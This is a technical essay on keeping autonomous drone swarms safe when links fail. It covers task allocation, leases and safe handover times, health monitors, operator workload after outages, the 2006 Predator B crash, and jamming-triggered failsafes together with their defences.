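*CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for drones with short-range radios. A drone can take a new task only if it has the right equipment, has room for another task, and can arrive before the deadline. In the paper's rescue scenario, a drone carrying food cannot take a medicine delivery. The method has no energy test because its model assumes that every drone has unlimited endurance.

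*Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction that limits how much work a drone can take on. Drones bid for sectors of a search area, the lowest bid wins, and no drone may bid more than its remaining budget. Bids rise with distance to the sector. With the simulation's values, a drone at the sector's centre bids 2 and one 10 metres away bids 4.

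Distance to a task is a poor guide to the energy it will take, because the task also changes the length of the trip home. The drone from the earlier battery example has 18 minutes of flight left and needs 12.4 minutes to get home, including its margin. Pylon 14 is 720 metres away, or one minute at 12 metres per second, and the inspection takes four minutes. If the pylon lies directly away from home, the return trip grows by 1.2 minutes, so the drone needs 18.6 minutes in total and fails the test. If the pylon lies towards home, the total is 16.2 minutes and the drone passes. A bid based only on distance would be the same in both cases.

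ASTM's (2022) standard for sharing flight plans between drone operators includes a distinction similar to the test for an active failsafe. A nonconforming drone has left its planned airspace but is expected to recover. A contingent drone is not expected to recover, and its operation can only end, so the operator needs a new plan before the drone can fly another task.

In a swarm where each drone bids for tasks itself, a drone on hold must store the hold and not bid until a person releases it. For example, the operator may have put drone 11 on hold just before the gateway failed, and its neighbours may have no record of the hold.

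### Health reports from a separate monitor

A drone with crashed software may keep reporting that it is healthy. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden therefore move the health check from the swarm software to the hardware-isolated safety monitor, which also enforces limits on the planner.

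The monitor turns raw fault data into a short report in three steps. Sensors first detect specific faults, such as a motor turning at the wrong speed. The monitor then compares each fault with a fixed threshold and rates the affected function as nominal, degraded or failed. Finally, it combines the ratings into a health vector:

*H* = ⟨navigation, propulsion, communication⟩

A drone with one weak motor reports ⟨nominal, degraded, nominal⟩. Other drones can use this without knowing anything about its motors.

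Three safety contracts connect the ratings to forced responses. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. The assumption is that the monitor has power and that the relevant sensors or radio hardware are active. While that holds, the monitor guarantees the following:

| Contract | Trigger | Rating | Forced response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | A motor's speed differs too much from its command, or battery voltage falls to a critical level | Degraded | Limit the drone's speed |
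| Navigation | The satellite positions are too poor for a reliable fix | Failed | Land |
| Communication | No valid heartbeat arrives in time, or the signal is too weak | Failed | Return to base |

The heartbeat in the communication contract comes from the other drones, not from the operator. If the swarm loses only the ground station, it carries on and replans over the vehicle-to-vehicle links. A drone flies home when it loses those links as well. A gateway failure would therefore leave all twenty power-line drones reassigning pylons among themselves unsupervised. The loss of contact would give them no new authority if the operator had already permitted those swaps, but the contracts don't check whether the operator did.

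The communication contract also tests only what a drone receives. If drone 12's transmitter breaks, heartbeats from its neighbours still arrive, so the monitor doesn't send it home. The neighbours receive nothing from drone 12, so they remove it from the active roster and divide its remaining pylons among themselves. Drone 12 then continues to pylon 14 while its replacement approaches. The challenge and response described for emergency stops would detect this fault.

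The health vector is also vulnerable on its way to other drones. The monitor computes it, but the mission computer, which the design treats as untrusted, broadcasts it. The framework requires authentication of every health report. To protect against a faulty mission computer as well as an outsider, the monitor itself would have to sign and timestamp each report so that the computer could not change it or resend an old one.

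### From a motor fault to a new assignment

In a worked example from the Mälardalen team, a short circuit cuts the thrust of one motor by 40% on a six-motor drone called D. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds, and has limited D's speed and switched it to a control scheme for four motors by 100 milliseconds. The swarm software broadcasts the new health vector by 200 milliseconds, and healthy neighbours have taken over D's search area by 500 milliseconds.

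The 100-millisecond limit comes from how fast the drone tips over. A thrust imbalance makes it rotate with angular acceleration *α*, and the time until it reaches the largest tilt *φ* from which it can recover is

√(2*φ* ÷ *α*)

For a 10-kilogram drone, the framework gives an imbalance of 60 newtons, an arm of 0.5 metres and a moment of inertia of 0.25 kg·m², so *α* is 120 radians per second squared. With a maximum tilt of 30 degrees (0.52 radians), the monitor has 93 milliseconds to act. The paper cites a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds as enough to support its target, but a monitor that used the full 100 milliseconds would act 7 milliseconds too late on this drone. A designer would have to set the limit for each aircraft.

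The half-second for reassigning the search area also looks optimistic. In a simulation by Giacomossi and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, reassignment took an average of 13.1 seconds after one drone failed and 17.7 seconds when two failed, though the times varied widely. Eight small drones searched a grid of 64 sectors in 100 runs of each set-up. The swarm found and confirmed its target in 99% of runs without faults, 97% with one fault and 93% with two, but the average search time rose from 223 seconds to 307 and then 382.

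In the simulation, each drone with a bad battery reported it and immediately released its sectors. A central program managed the auctions, and there were no radio losses. The simulation therefore supports reassigning work from a drone with a known fault, but it doesn't test what to do about one that has lost communication.

The health-vector architecture exists only on paper, supported by an analysis linking hazards to safeguards, a failure-rate model and the walkthrough of drone D. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues leave hardware tests, formal verification of the software and flight tests to future work.

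### Should a damaged drone relay radio messages?

After the fault, drone D doesn't go home. The swarm gives it a new job as a radio relay, which needs less agility than searching. The planner reaches this result through a cost for each drone and task:

cost = weight × distance to the task + health penalty

A healthy drone has no penalty. A degraded drone has an infinite penalty for tasks that require agility but a finite one for relaying, so it can still be assigned as a relay. Using it as a relay above the hill might restore contact with drone 12 and free a healthy drone for inspections.

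But the formula doesn't account for why the drone is degraded. A weak motor and a critically low battery both produce the rating "degraded", so the planner could assign a nearly empty drone to hover as a relay. Even with a full battery, a drone with motor trouble would run down faster than usual. Under ideal rotor theory, hovering on four of six rotors takes about 22% more power than hovering on all six. The formula also needs a case for "failed", and the safe choice is an infinite cost for every task.

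A damaged relay can also endanger the drones that depend on it. If drone D provides the only connection for five others and then lands, all five lose the swarm's heartbeat, and their communication contracts send them home together. Using a degraded drone as a relay conflicts with the framework's failure-rate model, which assumes that such a drone gets home within about ten minutes.

The relay role is easier to defend under narrower conditions. The monitor should have identified the cause of the fault, the fault should be stable, and the drone should pass the energy test with its higher power use included. The drone could then relay from points along its route home, for a fixed time and over empty ground, provided it is not any other drone's only link. A drone returning because of an unexplained fault should be left to return.

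### How drones divide tasks without a leader

The cost formula ranks drones for one task. When many drones and tasks are involved and no central server is available, the drones need a procedure for agreeing on who does what. The standard one is the consensus-based bundle algorithm, or CBBA. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies it to satellites, describes two alternating phases, in which each vehicle first builds a list alone and then compares it with others. In practice there are three steps:

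1. **Bid.** Each drone adds tasks to its own ordered list, up to a maximum length, and calculates a bid from how much each task adds to its score.
2. **Share.** It sends its neighbours the best bids it knows of and the drone behind each one.
3. **Resolve.** If two drones have listed the same task, the higher bid wins. The loser drops that task and everything it had added afterwards, because those bids assumed it would do the lost task. It then bids again.

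Suppose drones 12 and 13 both list pylon 14, with bids of 90 and 80. If their messages get through, drone 13 drops the pylon and looks for other work. If the network splits before they can exchange bids, each has the highest bid it knows of, so both fly to pylon 14 even though neither has miscalculated. As Liu and Zhang explain, CBBA tolerates a changing network only if the links that appear over a limited period together connect every drone, directly or through others.

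Electing a new leader doesn't prevent duplicate assignments. In *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms*, each group that loses contact with the rest elects its own leader and keeps its own copy of the task board, so two leaders can assign the same pylon. The copies use a data format that lets them merge later, but by then drones from both groups may already be flying to it.

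A partly working link can cause the same problem. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, proves that when two drones in this design claim the same position and receive each other's current claims, exactly one gives way. If only one message arrives, both may keep the position or both may abandon it. With a loss probability *q* in each direction, the chance of a successful two-way exchange within *n* rounds is at least

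1 − (1 − (1 − *q*)²)ⁿ

If half of all messages are lost, this is 25% for one round and 94% for ten. These figures assume that losses are independent; losses that come in bursts would make a long disagreement more likely.

In Horaira's design, a drone's claim on a position works much like a lease, because it weakens unless the drone keeps renewing it. In simulations with 34 drones, very short radio range and 50% message loss, a version of CBBA with permanent claims completed the formation in 5% of runs. Permanent claims failed because one wrong claim could block a position for good. A version with expiring claims, in which drones could also bid again for better positions, succeeded in 89% of runs before tuning and 99% afterwards.

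However, a working drone with a broken radio also loses priority to any competitor once other drones haven't heard from it for longer than a set period. Collision avoidance therefore works separately from the claims, using positions that each drone senses directly. Drones overlapped in only 5 of 21,088 simulated runs, although the simulation assumed perfect sensing of neighbours.

### What poor communication costs

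Liu and Zhang simulated drone networks that stay split for most of a mission. Their main simulations used 6 to 16 drones in a field 10 kilometres square, with a radio range of 250 metres. A separate scaling test went up to 128 drones and 384 tasks. In the representative case, ten drones shared 30 tasks and had only about 15 contacts between pairs during a mission, with a median length of 12 seconds.

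CC-OPI lets drones renegotiate tasks as they fly. A drone recalculates its plan when another drone enters or leaves range, when it finishes a task, and at regular intervals. CC-OPI penalises distant tasks, so each drone tends to stay near its starting point. Once a drone is within 50 metres of its next task, no other drone can take that task through bidding.

The table gives the share of reachable tasks that a suitable drone started by the deadline, averaged over 30 random cases:

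| Method | Communication | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CBBA, plan fixed at the start | 250 m range | 59% |
| CBBA, renegotiating in flight | 250 m range | 71% |
| Fixed territories | 250 m range | 72% |
| CC-OPI | 250 m range | 79% |
| CBBA, plan fixed at the start | Everyone connected | 82% |

Renegotiating in flight accounted for most of the improvement over the fixed plan. Fixed territories did about as well as renegotiated CBBA, which makes them attractive to an operator who values predictability. A method that assumes complete information about the fleet completed 90% of tasks when all drones were connected, but only 25% with short-range radios.

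CC-OPI's completion rate fell by only about half a percentage point when the simulation also dropped 30% or 50% of messages between drones in range, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Reassignments wasted 44.7 kilometres of the fleet's travel without message loss. This rose by 4.7 kilometres at 30% loss and by 7.5 kilometres, or about 17%, at 50% loss.

This trade would be harder on a battery-powered fleet than the simulation suggests. Even without message loss, the average drone wasted about 4.5 kilometres of travel. At 12 metres per second, that takes just over six minutes, a third of the battery time in the earlier example. Real inspection drones may fly shorter distances, but the planner would still have to account for the wasted travel.

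Duplicate assignments also matter less in the simulation than they would beside a real power line. If two drones reach the same task, the later one detects that the other is already working and abandons the task. This prevents duplicate work, but only after both drones have flown to the same place.

### When may a replacement enter?

Several published designs reassign a silent drone's work without first confirming that it has left. *LAEI* can do so when heartbeats go missing. *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) treats a communication breakdown like damage and releases the drone's current task immediately. In *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (Siham and Ali, 2025), a lead drone reassigns the tasks of any drone that fails or stops responding, with no specified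 waiting period.

Reassigning a silent drone's task can bring two working drones together. Suppose the server declares drone 12 lost after five seconds without contact and sends drone 13, which is 200 metres away, to inspect the same pylon. At 20 metres per second, drone 13 arrives 15 seconds after the last contact with drone 12, when drone 12 may still have a valid lease to inspect the pylon.

With leases, the server can calculate a safe time instead. Drone 12 has a 30-second lease, its clock may differ from the server's by one second, and it needs at most 20 seconds to leave the area:

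30 + 1 + 20 = 51 seconds

| Time since the last renewal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The server sends drone 12 its last renewal |
| 30 s | The lease expires by the server's clock |
| 31 s | The lease has expired by drone 12's clock, even if that clock is one second slow |
| 51 s | Drone 12 has left, and a replacement may enter |

The server counts from the last renewal it sent, not the last reply it received, because if only drone 12's transmitter has failed, renewals still reach it and extend its lease. If the server stops renewing after ten seconds without a reply, it can admit a replacement 61 seconds after the last reply. The lease must also carry a fixed expiry time, so that late delivery of a renewal doesn't extend it.

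The replacement drone can use the wait to travel or do other work. If drone 13 needs 40 seconds to reach the edge of the area, it can set off during the countdown and wait there for the last 11 seconds. It could also start with a pylon outside drone 12's lease and go to pylon 14 later.

This works only if drone 12 follows its lease and leaves. A lease that ends in a hold doesn't allow a handover, because the drone stays beside the pylon. Landing may not clear the area either. The 20 seconds allowed for the exit must also be enough in bad weather. At 12 metres per second, a drone covers 240 metres in that time, but a headwind of 4 metres per second lengthens the trip to 30 seconds and raises the safe entry time to 61. The drones also need separate entry and exit routes, or they could meet at the boundary.

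The calculation protects the drones only if drone 12 complies with its lease. If its planner keeps the last assignment, for instance, the server will admit drone 13 at 51 seconds while drone 12 is still in the area. If they fly towards each other at 12 metres per second each, both need the 48 metres from the earlier braking example to stop, so they must detect each other from at least 96 metres away. A sensor with a 30-metre range would detect the other drone too late for them to stop.

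Waiting a few seconds longer doesn't help if a drone doesn't stop when its lease expires. Its battery is the only time limit that doesn't depend on its software, and when the battery runs out, the drone may come down on the work site. This is another reason for the safety monitor, not the planner, to enforce the lease. Where a collision could hurt someone, the operator should also look for evidence that drone 12 has left, such as a camera image or a position report relayed by a neighbouring drone.

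### Rejecting old orders

Drone 12 may regain contact after drone 13 has taken over. If a delayed copy of drone 12's old order then arrives, drone 12 could turn back towards pylon 14. Version numbers prevent this. Suppose order 7 gave the pylon to drone 12 and order 8 reassigned it to drone 13. Once drone 12 has received order 8, it rejects order 7 however late that message arrives.

Factory robots already use numbered orders. Coaty's *V3 0.Order* documents the order message in VDA 5050, a standard for mobile robots and fleet control from the German automotive association VDA (2026). Each order has an identifier and an update number that starts at zero. If a robot rejects an update, it returns the update's number so the control software can tell which one failed.

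A version number cannot stop a drone that is still isolated, because drone 12 will treat order 7 as current until it receives order 8. The lease has to end the drone's work while communication is lost, and the version number then prevents the old order from taking effect after contact returns. Other equipment can also check the number. A landing pad that has received order 8 could refuse a drone that presents order 7, provided the drone has somewhere else to land.

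The numbers must also come from one source. If a split swarm has two leaders, both may issue an order 8, and the drones can't tell from the number which order to follow. Liu and Zhang found a similar problem with records of completed tasks, where two drones can have the same version number but different records. Their method therefore merges the records instead of comparing version numbers, and it never removes a completed task. This prevents a stale message from reopening finished work, but if the photographs of pylon 14 turn out to be blurred, the operator has to create a new task to retake them.

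Records of abandoned work need similar protection. In Horaira's design, a drone that gives up a position replaces its claim with a marker. Without the marker, a neighbour with an old copy of the claim could restore it.

### What a returning drone must prove

A returning drone should stay in its failsafe until it has passed a set of checks. The sequence below is a synthesis, not a published procedure:

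1. The drone proves its identity and completes a fresh two-way challenge.
2. It reports its current position, health and battery, along with any failsafe or human hold still in force.
3. It reports what it did while out of contact, including unfinished work.
4. It discards its old leases and confirms the latest order numbers, boundaries and landing sites.
5. The operator approves its return to service, and the server runs the eight tests again before issuing a new lease.

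The third step requires drones to keep observations separate from predictions. In the system designed by Karakasis and Saad, an isolated drone predicts the messages it would have received from its neighbours. It uses those predictions to decide where to fly but keeps them out of its map. Drone 12 should likewise keep predictions out of its inspection record. It may have predicted that drone 13 would finish pylon 17, but it should report only the pylons it inspected itself.

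The link should also stay up for a while before the drone gets new work, but this wait can't be too long. In Liu and Zhang's simulation, half of all contacts lasted 12 seconds or less, so a rule requiring ten stable seconds would leave little time for anything else in those contacts. The drone can send its report when contact begins, so that the information survives if the link drops again, and wait for a steadier connection before it accepts a task.

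Drone 12 shouldn't automatically get pylon 14 back, even if it is now the closest drone. Drone 13 may be halfway through the inspection, and another handover would require another safe exit. When Liu and Zhang let CBBA reopen its assignments in flight without protecting work in progress, tasks changed hands a median of 660 times per mission, compared with 19 for CC-OPI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CBBA's count includes every later task that a drone drops after losing one. But CBBA also sent more than twice as many messages per completed task as CC-OPI.

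## How does an operator take back control of many drones at once?

A drone that regains contact has to pass a set of checks before it gets new work, and the last check needs the operator's approval. After a gateway failure, twenty drones need that approval within minutes of each other. The operator also has to work out where each drone is, what it has started doing on its own and which earlier commands it received.

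### What the operator sees during an outage

Suppose the power-line drones use the PX4 settings from the earlier example, and the gateway fails while drone 12 is flying away from home at 20 metres per second. Its icon freezes on the map, but the drone flies on for 200 metres, hovers, and turns for home 35 seconds after the failure. If the gateway recovers 60 seconds after it failed, drone 12 has flown about 500 metres back, not allowing for the time it needs to climb and accelerate. It is then about 300 metres closer to home than its icon and flying in the opposite direction.

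Drones also reconnect at different times. Fourteen might report within a second or two of the gateway's recovery and four more half a minute later, while two remain out of contact because they are behind a hill or have their own faults. For a while, the map shows some live positions and some that are a minute old. Unless the display marks the old ones, the operator may send a drone through airspace that looks empty but is occupied.

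*FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, divides situational awareness into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what happens next. An outage cuts off new facts, so the operator has to rely on anticipation. The control station can help by running the same stored rules the drones follow to estimate where each drone should be. It should show these estimates together in one view, because *FleetScape* warns that many interfaces spread information over camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps, which makes it hard to keep a coherent picture of the fleet.

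### What to show for each drone

The table brings together the information an operator would need in a scenario where the gateway failed 60 seconds ago and has just recovered. The operator has ordered drones 9 and 12 to hold.

| Drone | Last confirmed state | Predicted action | Next automatic step | Last command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 s ago: returning, battery 58% | Keeps returning | Lands at pad 2 in 4 min | None |
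| 9 | 2 s ago: returning, battery 51% | Stops and hovers | Leaves for home in 3 min | Hold: received, not yet carried out |
| 12 | 60 s ago: flying to pylon 14, battery 55% | Probably returning | Lands at pad 3 in about 5 min | Hold: sent, no reply |

The prediction for drone 12 is uncertain because its countdown began when it last received a heartbeat, and the ground has no record of that time. If the drone's transmitter has also failed, the drone may have started its return late, or it may have received the hold after the gateway recovered and obeyed it without being able to reply. The display should keep showing these possibilities until a report from the drone confirms what it did.

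An interface from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested large swarms of air and ground robots in mock towns, had several of these features. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a virtual-reality map on which the commander points at a vehicle to see its battery level, its current task and whether its reports are up to date. The symbol for each order changes as the order progresses, and a synthetic voice announces failures.

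### Too many alarms, or none

When the gateway fails, one alarm giving the number of drones, their area and the time of loss would be more informative than twenty identical alarms. The display can then show separate alarms only for drones that need a different response, such as one with too little battery to get home.

PX4 offers a more drastic way to reduce alarms. With the setting described earlier, a drone that loses the hand-held controller goes into an ordinary hold without raising an alarm. This helps an operator flying several drones from one station, who might steer drone 7 around a crane by hand and then turn to drone 8. Drone 7 should stop and wait, without an alarm to distract the operator.

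The same silent hold follows if the controller's battery dies or a jammer blocks its signal. The operator then sees a drone in hold mode, as if someone had told it to wait. The setting also makes drones on a planned route ignore the loss of the controller, so an operator may not discover that the controller is dead until picking it up to override a drone.

A better compromise would keep the hold quiet but display its cause, for example "holding: controller lost". The station could sound an alarm if the operator had not deliberately released the drone, or if several drones lost the controller at the same time.

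### Who wins when commands conflict?

An operator can usually override PX4's automatic hold by switching flight mode. The development version of PX4 limits this override at its inner and outer boundaries. The operator can take over after a drone stops at the inner boundary, but if the drone then crosses the outer boundary, PX4 still applies the more severe of the two boundary actions. With the default inner action, PX4 also rejects a "go to" command whose target lies outside the inner boundary.

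This is a sensible pattern for other conflicts too. The operator may know something the drone doesn't, such as that the landing site is occupied, and should be able to replace a mild failsafe. The last safeguard for people on the ground should be harder to overrule, particularly just after an outage, when the operator's information may be wrong. The rules below extend the pattern:

| Conflict | Suggested rule |
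|---|---|
| Operator against an automatic hold or return | The operator wins, by a deliberate change of mode |
| Operator against the outer boundary | The boundary wins |
| Two operators | One has command of each drone, but either can order a hold |
| Hold against resume | The hold stands until its author or a named successor releases it |
| Old order against the present situation | The drone rejects an order that has expired |

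Two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm on the last day of a field exercise in November 2021. One took the western half of the town and the other took the eastern half. They sat in the same room, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Adams and colleagues report that one commander found the work easier than usual because he trusted the other to look after the other half. The second found it harder because he had to announce orders that might conflict, and near the dividing line he couldn't always tell whose order had caused what he saw. The researchers couldn't tell either, because the log didn't record who had issued each order, so systems should label every order with the name of the commander who issued it.

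The version numbers described earlier reject an order that a newer one has replaced, but an order delayed in a queue may still be the newest, so movement orders also need an expiry time. Suppose the operator tells drone 12 to descend to 15 metres over an open field just as the gateway fails. The order waits in a queue for 60 seconds and arrives when the drone is flying home above trees. An expiry time of a few seconds would prevent the descent. The server should also discard unsent movement orders when it declares the link lost, and prompt the operator to issue them again. It can keep resending a hold, however, because a multicopter that stops late is usually still safe, while one that lands late may come down on a road.

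Separate radio links can also conflict. In 2006, the Predator B, a large surveillance drone, had a direct radio link and a satellite link. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the aircraft ignored satellite commands whenever the direct link was active. A fixed priority like this prevents two stations from steering one aircraft at once, provided everyone in both stations knows which link has priority.

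### Why the task should not resume with the link

If all twenty drones resumed work as soon as they regained contact, fourteen would turn round at once and fly back towards six that were still coming home. Each would also follow a plan approved before the outage, with less battery than that plan assumed. ICAO prevents this by requiring the remote pilot to act before an aircraft leaves the lost link state.

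PX4 applies a similar rule to faults in its satellite receivers. If the fault clears during the short hold before a return or landing, the drone skips that action and continues its mission. Once the return or landing has started, PX4 continues it even if the fault clears, so other people can predict the drone's course.

Approving twenty drones separately would take time, so the software should prepare a plan for the whole fleet. It could list the drones that have passed their checks, propose tasks for them and let the operator approve the list in one step. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) cites evidence that operators perform better when automation acts unless they veto it than when it waits for their consent. After an outage, however, an operator may fail to veto a plan only because they are still locating some of the drones, so waiting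 for consent is safer, even if it is slower.

The operator may also find it easier to take drones back a few at a time. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen viewers saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, whose size stayed the same or changed by two drones between clips. The other eighteen saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to sixteen.

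Viewers generally rated their workload the same or lower when the swarm had grown by two or four than when its size had not changed. When it had grown by eight, that advantage disappeared and accuracy fell. Hunt and colleagues suggest easing operators in with small increases. However, the differences were modest, and the viewers did not have to command drones or deal with lost links, so this result is not enough reason to make a drone with little battery left wait its turn.

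### How many drones can one person supervise?

Researchers often estimate how many drones one person can manage with a ratio called fan-out, which divides the time a drone can work usefully without attention by the time the operator then spends on it. If each drone works for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage about 20. This estimate assumes that the drones need attention at different times. After a gateway failure, all 20 need it at once, and the last one waits nine and a half minutes. With the 5.6 minutes of holding time from the earlier battery example, the operator could deal with 11 drones before the other 9 had to leave for home.

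The OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, is the best-known test with real vehicles. Adams and colleagues studied two commanders, who took turns directing the swarm to search buildings, find targets and respond to simulated threats. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. Software estimated workload every five seconds from sensor recordings of heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 estimates over twelve shifts, 377, or about 3%, exceeded the overload threshold.

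Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. Their exercise shows this for the two people tested, but both had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years. The team couldn't measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker. Instead, it used average values from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, although watching many vehicles is a large part of a swarm commander's job.

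The mobile network failed repeatedly during the test, although link loss was not a planned part of it. The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came while the team was restarting its systems during network trouble. Later in that shift, the commander launched a mission and the display stopped updating. Some older drones began to fall, probably because of strong wind, but the commander couldn't issue orders until position reports returned. He began ordering that model home six minutes after the launch.

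The other commander recalled giving orders when the reports were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," he said. On another day, the longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were active, which were disabled and which needed new batteries. An operator has to work out the same things when contact returns. Both commanders also said that choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload, so a system that can't yet assign tasks automatically after an outage will create the most work when the operator is already busiest.

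In a later simulator study, *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, in two one-hour sessions. The pilots supervised 25 to 30 aircraft in the first session and 80 to 100 in the second. In each session, they encountered one crewed aircraft, then two, and then bad weather. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range.

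Adams and her co-workers overstate this result when they say it debunks the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Every pilot managed the larger fleet second, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload, and the eye-tracking data for that session came from only six pilots. The aircraft also handled most events themselves. When the weather turned bad, the correct response was to pause the whole operation, which takes about as much effort for 100 drones as for 25. The study didn't test link loss, after which each drone may need a different response.

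Pilots struggled with far fewer aircraft when each one needed individual attention. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes a simulation in which certified pilots each supervised four large firefighting drones, following radio instructions from a coordinator and steering individual drones away from other traffic. They managed all four even in complex situations, but performed worse when other aircraft entered the area, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant places. Of these studies, this simulation is the closest to several drones failing at once, although the university's account doesn't mention lost links.

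Together, the studies suggest that an operator's limit depends less on the number of drones than on how many need a separate decision at the same moment. Another OFFSET team, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), divided the work among a commander who plans the mission, an operator who works with the swarm, and a "swarm health engineer." In an outage, one person on such a team could trace the fault while another deals with the drones.

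### When control moves to another console

If the operator's console fails, the operator has to move control to another one. A Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 after such a transfer. It was patrolling the border at night for US Customs and Border Protection, and a contractor's pilot was flying it from a control station with two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot used the first and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second.

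Each console had a lever whose function depended on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. On the aircraft console, the forward position kept fuel flowing and the middle position shut off the engine. On the camera console, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the checklist therefore required the pilot to match the levers before switching control between consoles.

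The first console froze, and the pilot switched to the second without using the checklist. He later told investigators he was in a "hurry". The lever was in the middle position, so the transfer cut off the fuel. He noticed the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main view didn't show engine data, and the station used one warning tone for every fault. A technician heard the tone and thought it meant the satellite link was lost.

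The pilot believed the second console had frozen too, so the crew switched off the ground transmitter to make the aircraft start its lost-link procedure and climb to 15,000 feet. But its engine had stopped, so it couldn't climb. It glided below the reach of the direct radio, and it had already shut down its satellite link to save battery power. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, without injuring anyone. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

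The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as part of the probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor who should have been in the station. The pilot had 27 hours on this type of aircraft and, according to the NTSB, had not completed the training exercises on handing over control. But the design also made the mistake easy. In July 2004, the engine of a closely related Coast Guard drone had stopped after a similar mistake in switching between consoles, and its crew restarted it.

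A transfer should therefore leave the aircraft's settings unchanged until the new operator deliberately changes them. Designers proposed blocking transfers at the Predator station while the levers were in different positions, but the NTSB had not been able to assess this change when it wrote its recommendations. The NTSB also asked for distinct warnings, ranked by urgency.

A fleet console needs the same protection, because one wrong setting could reach twenty drones at once. Before taking command, the new console should read each drone's current mode, speed limit, return height and active holds, and block the transfer if its settings differ. The operator can then transfer one drone, check that it responds as expected and transfer the rest. If the old console still works, it should keep command of each drone until that drone has acknowledged the new one. If the old console has frozen, as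 at Nogales, the drones should hold or continue under their existing leases while the new console collects their settings.

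## How can attackers misuse failsafes and stop commands?

An attacker with a jammer can trigger a failsafe from outside, as the Nogales crew tried to do by switching off their own transmitter. If the power-line drones turn for home after 35 seconds without contact, anyone who can block their link for that long can end the inspection without a password. Air traffic controllers want lost-link behaviour to be predictable, and public manuals list the default settings, so a designer should assume that the attacker knows what the drones will do when they lose contact.

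### Jamming a fleet into its failsafe

Small drones are especially exposed to jamming because many use the same unlicensed radio bands as Wi-Fi, as Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*. They cite real-world demonstrations in which modest interference forced commercial multicopters into failsafe modes. Attackers often have the advantage of being closer to the drone than its control station is. In free space, the signal from a jammer 500 metres from drone 12 is 100 times as strong when it reaches the drone as the signal from an equally powerful control station 5 kilometres away.

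The attacker's gain depends on the stored response. The limits in the last column are a synthesis:

| Response to lost link | What a jammer gains | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The operator can't override or stop the drone | A lease that ends the task |
| Hold | The drone drains its battery in the jammed area | A departure time based on the trip home |
| Return | Work stops and the fleet gathers at known sites | Several approved routes and sites |
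| Land | The drone comes down within the attacker's reach | A preference for guarded landing sites |
| Terminate | Noise alone destroys the drone | A rule against terminating for lost contact alone |

Suppose a jammer covers 600 metres of the route. A drone that flew straight through at 20 metres per second would regain contact after 30 seconds. With the PX4 settings from the earlier example, it instead stops after 200 metres, hovers in the jammed area for 25 seconds and turns back. If it resumed its task as soon as the link returned, it could fly in and out of the jammed area until its battery ran low. Requiring the operator's approval before the task resumes prevents this loop.

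Frequency hopping is light enough for small drones. Both ends of the link change channels in a shared sequence, although Sharifi and colleagues warn that some jammers can follow the hops. Antenna arrays that suppress interference are usually too heavy. A second link on another band forces the attacker to jam both links, but it adds weight, uses power and gives the operator another receiver to protect. It also helps little if both links pass through the same gateway.

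Varied return routes make an ambush harder. If the operator randomly assigns drones to four landing sites before each flight, an attacker waiting at one site will meet about a quarter of them. The drones shouldn't choose at random in the air, because that would disrupt the planned heights and landing order. The operator can share the plan privately with air traffic control before takeoff. Each drone needs enough battery to reach its assigned site, even if another is closer.

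An attacker may be able to disrupt drone commands sent over a mobile network without using a jammer. Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, tested drone commands over 5G. On a commercial network core, traffic from another subscriber's device caused 34 of 209 commands to be lost, while only 2.8% of simple connection tests failed. If heartbeats were lost at the same 16% rate, independently of one another, a rule that declares the link lost after five misses in a row would trigger only about once every three hours, while about one in six of the operator's stop commands would be lost.

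In another test, the team crashed two control functions in an open-source network core without tampering with the drone or its messages. They used software flaws that the core's maintainers have since fixed. When the simulated drone moved to a new base station, its connection didn't recover, the heartbeats stopped and the failsafe started. The failsafe was a timer in a test script, so the test shows how the link can fail but not how a real autopilot would fly afterwards.

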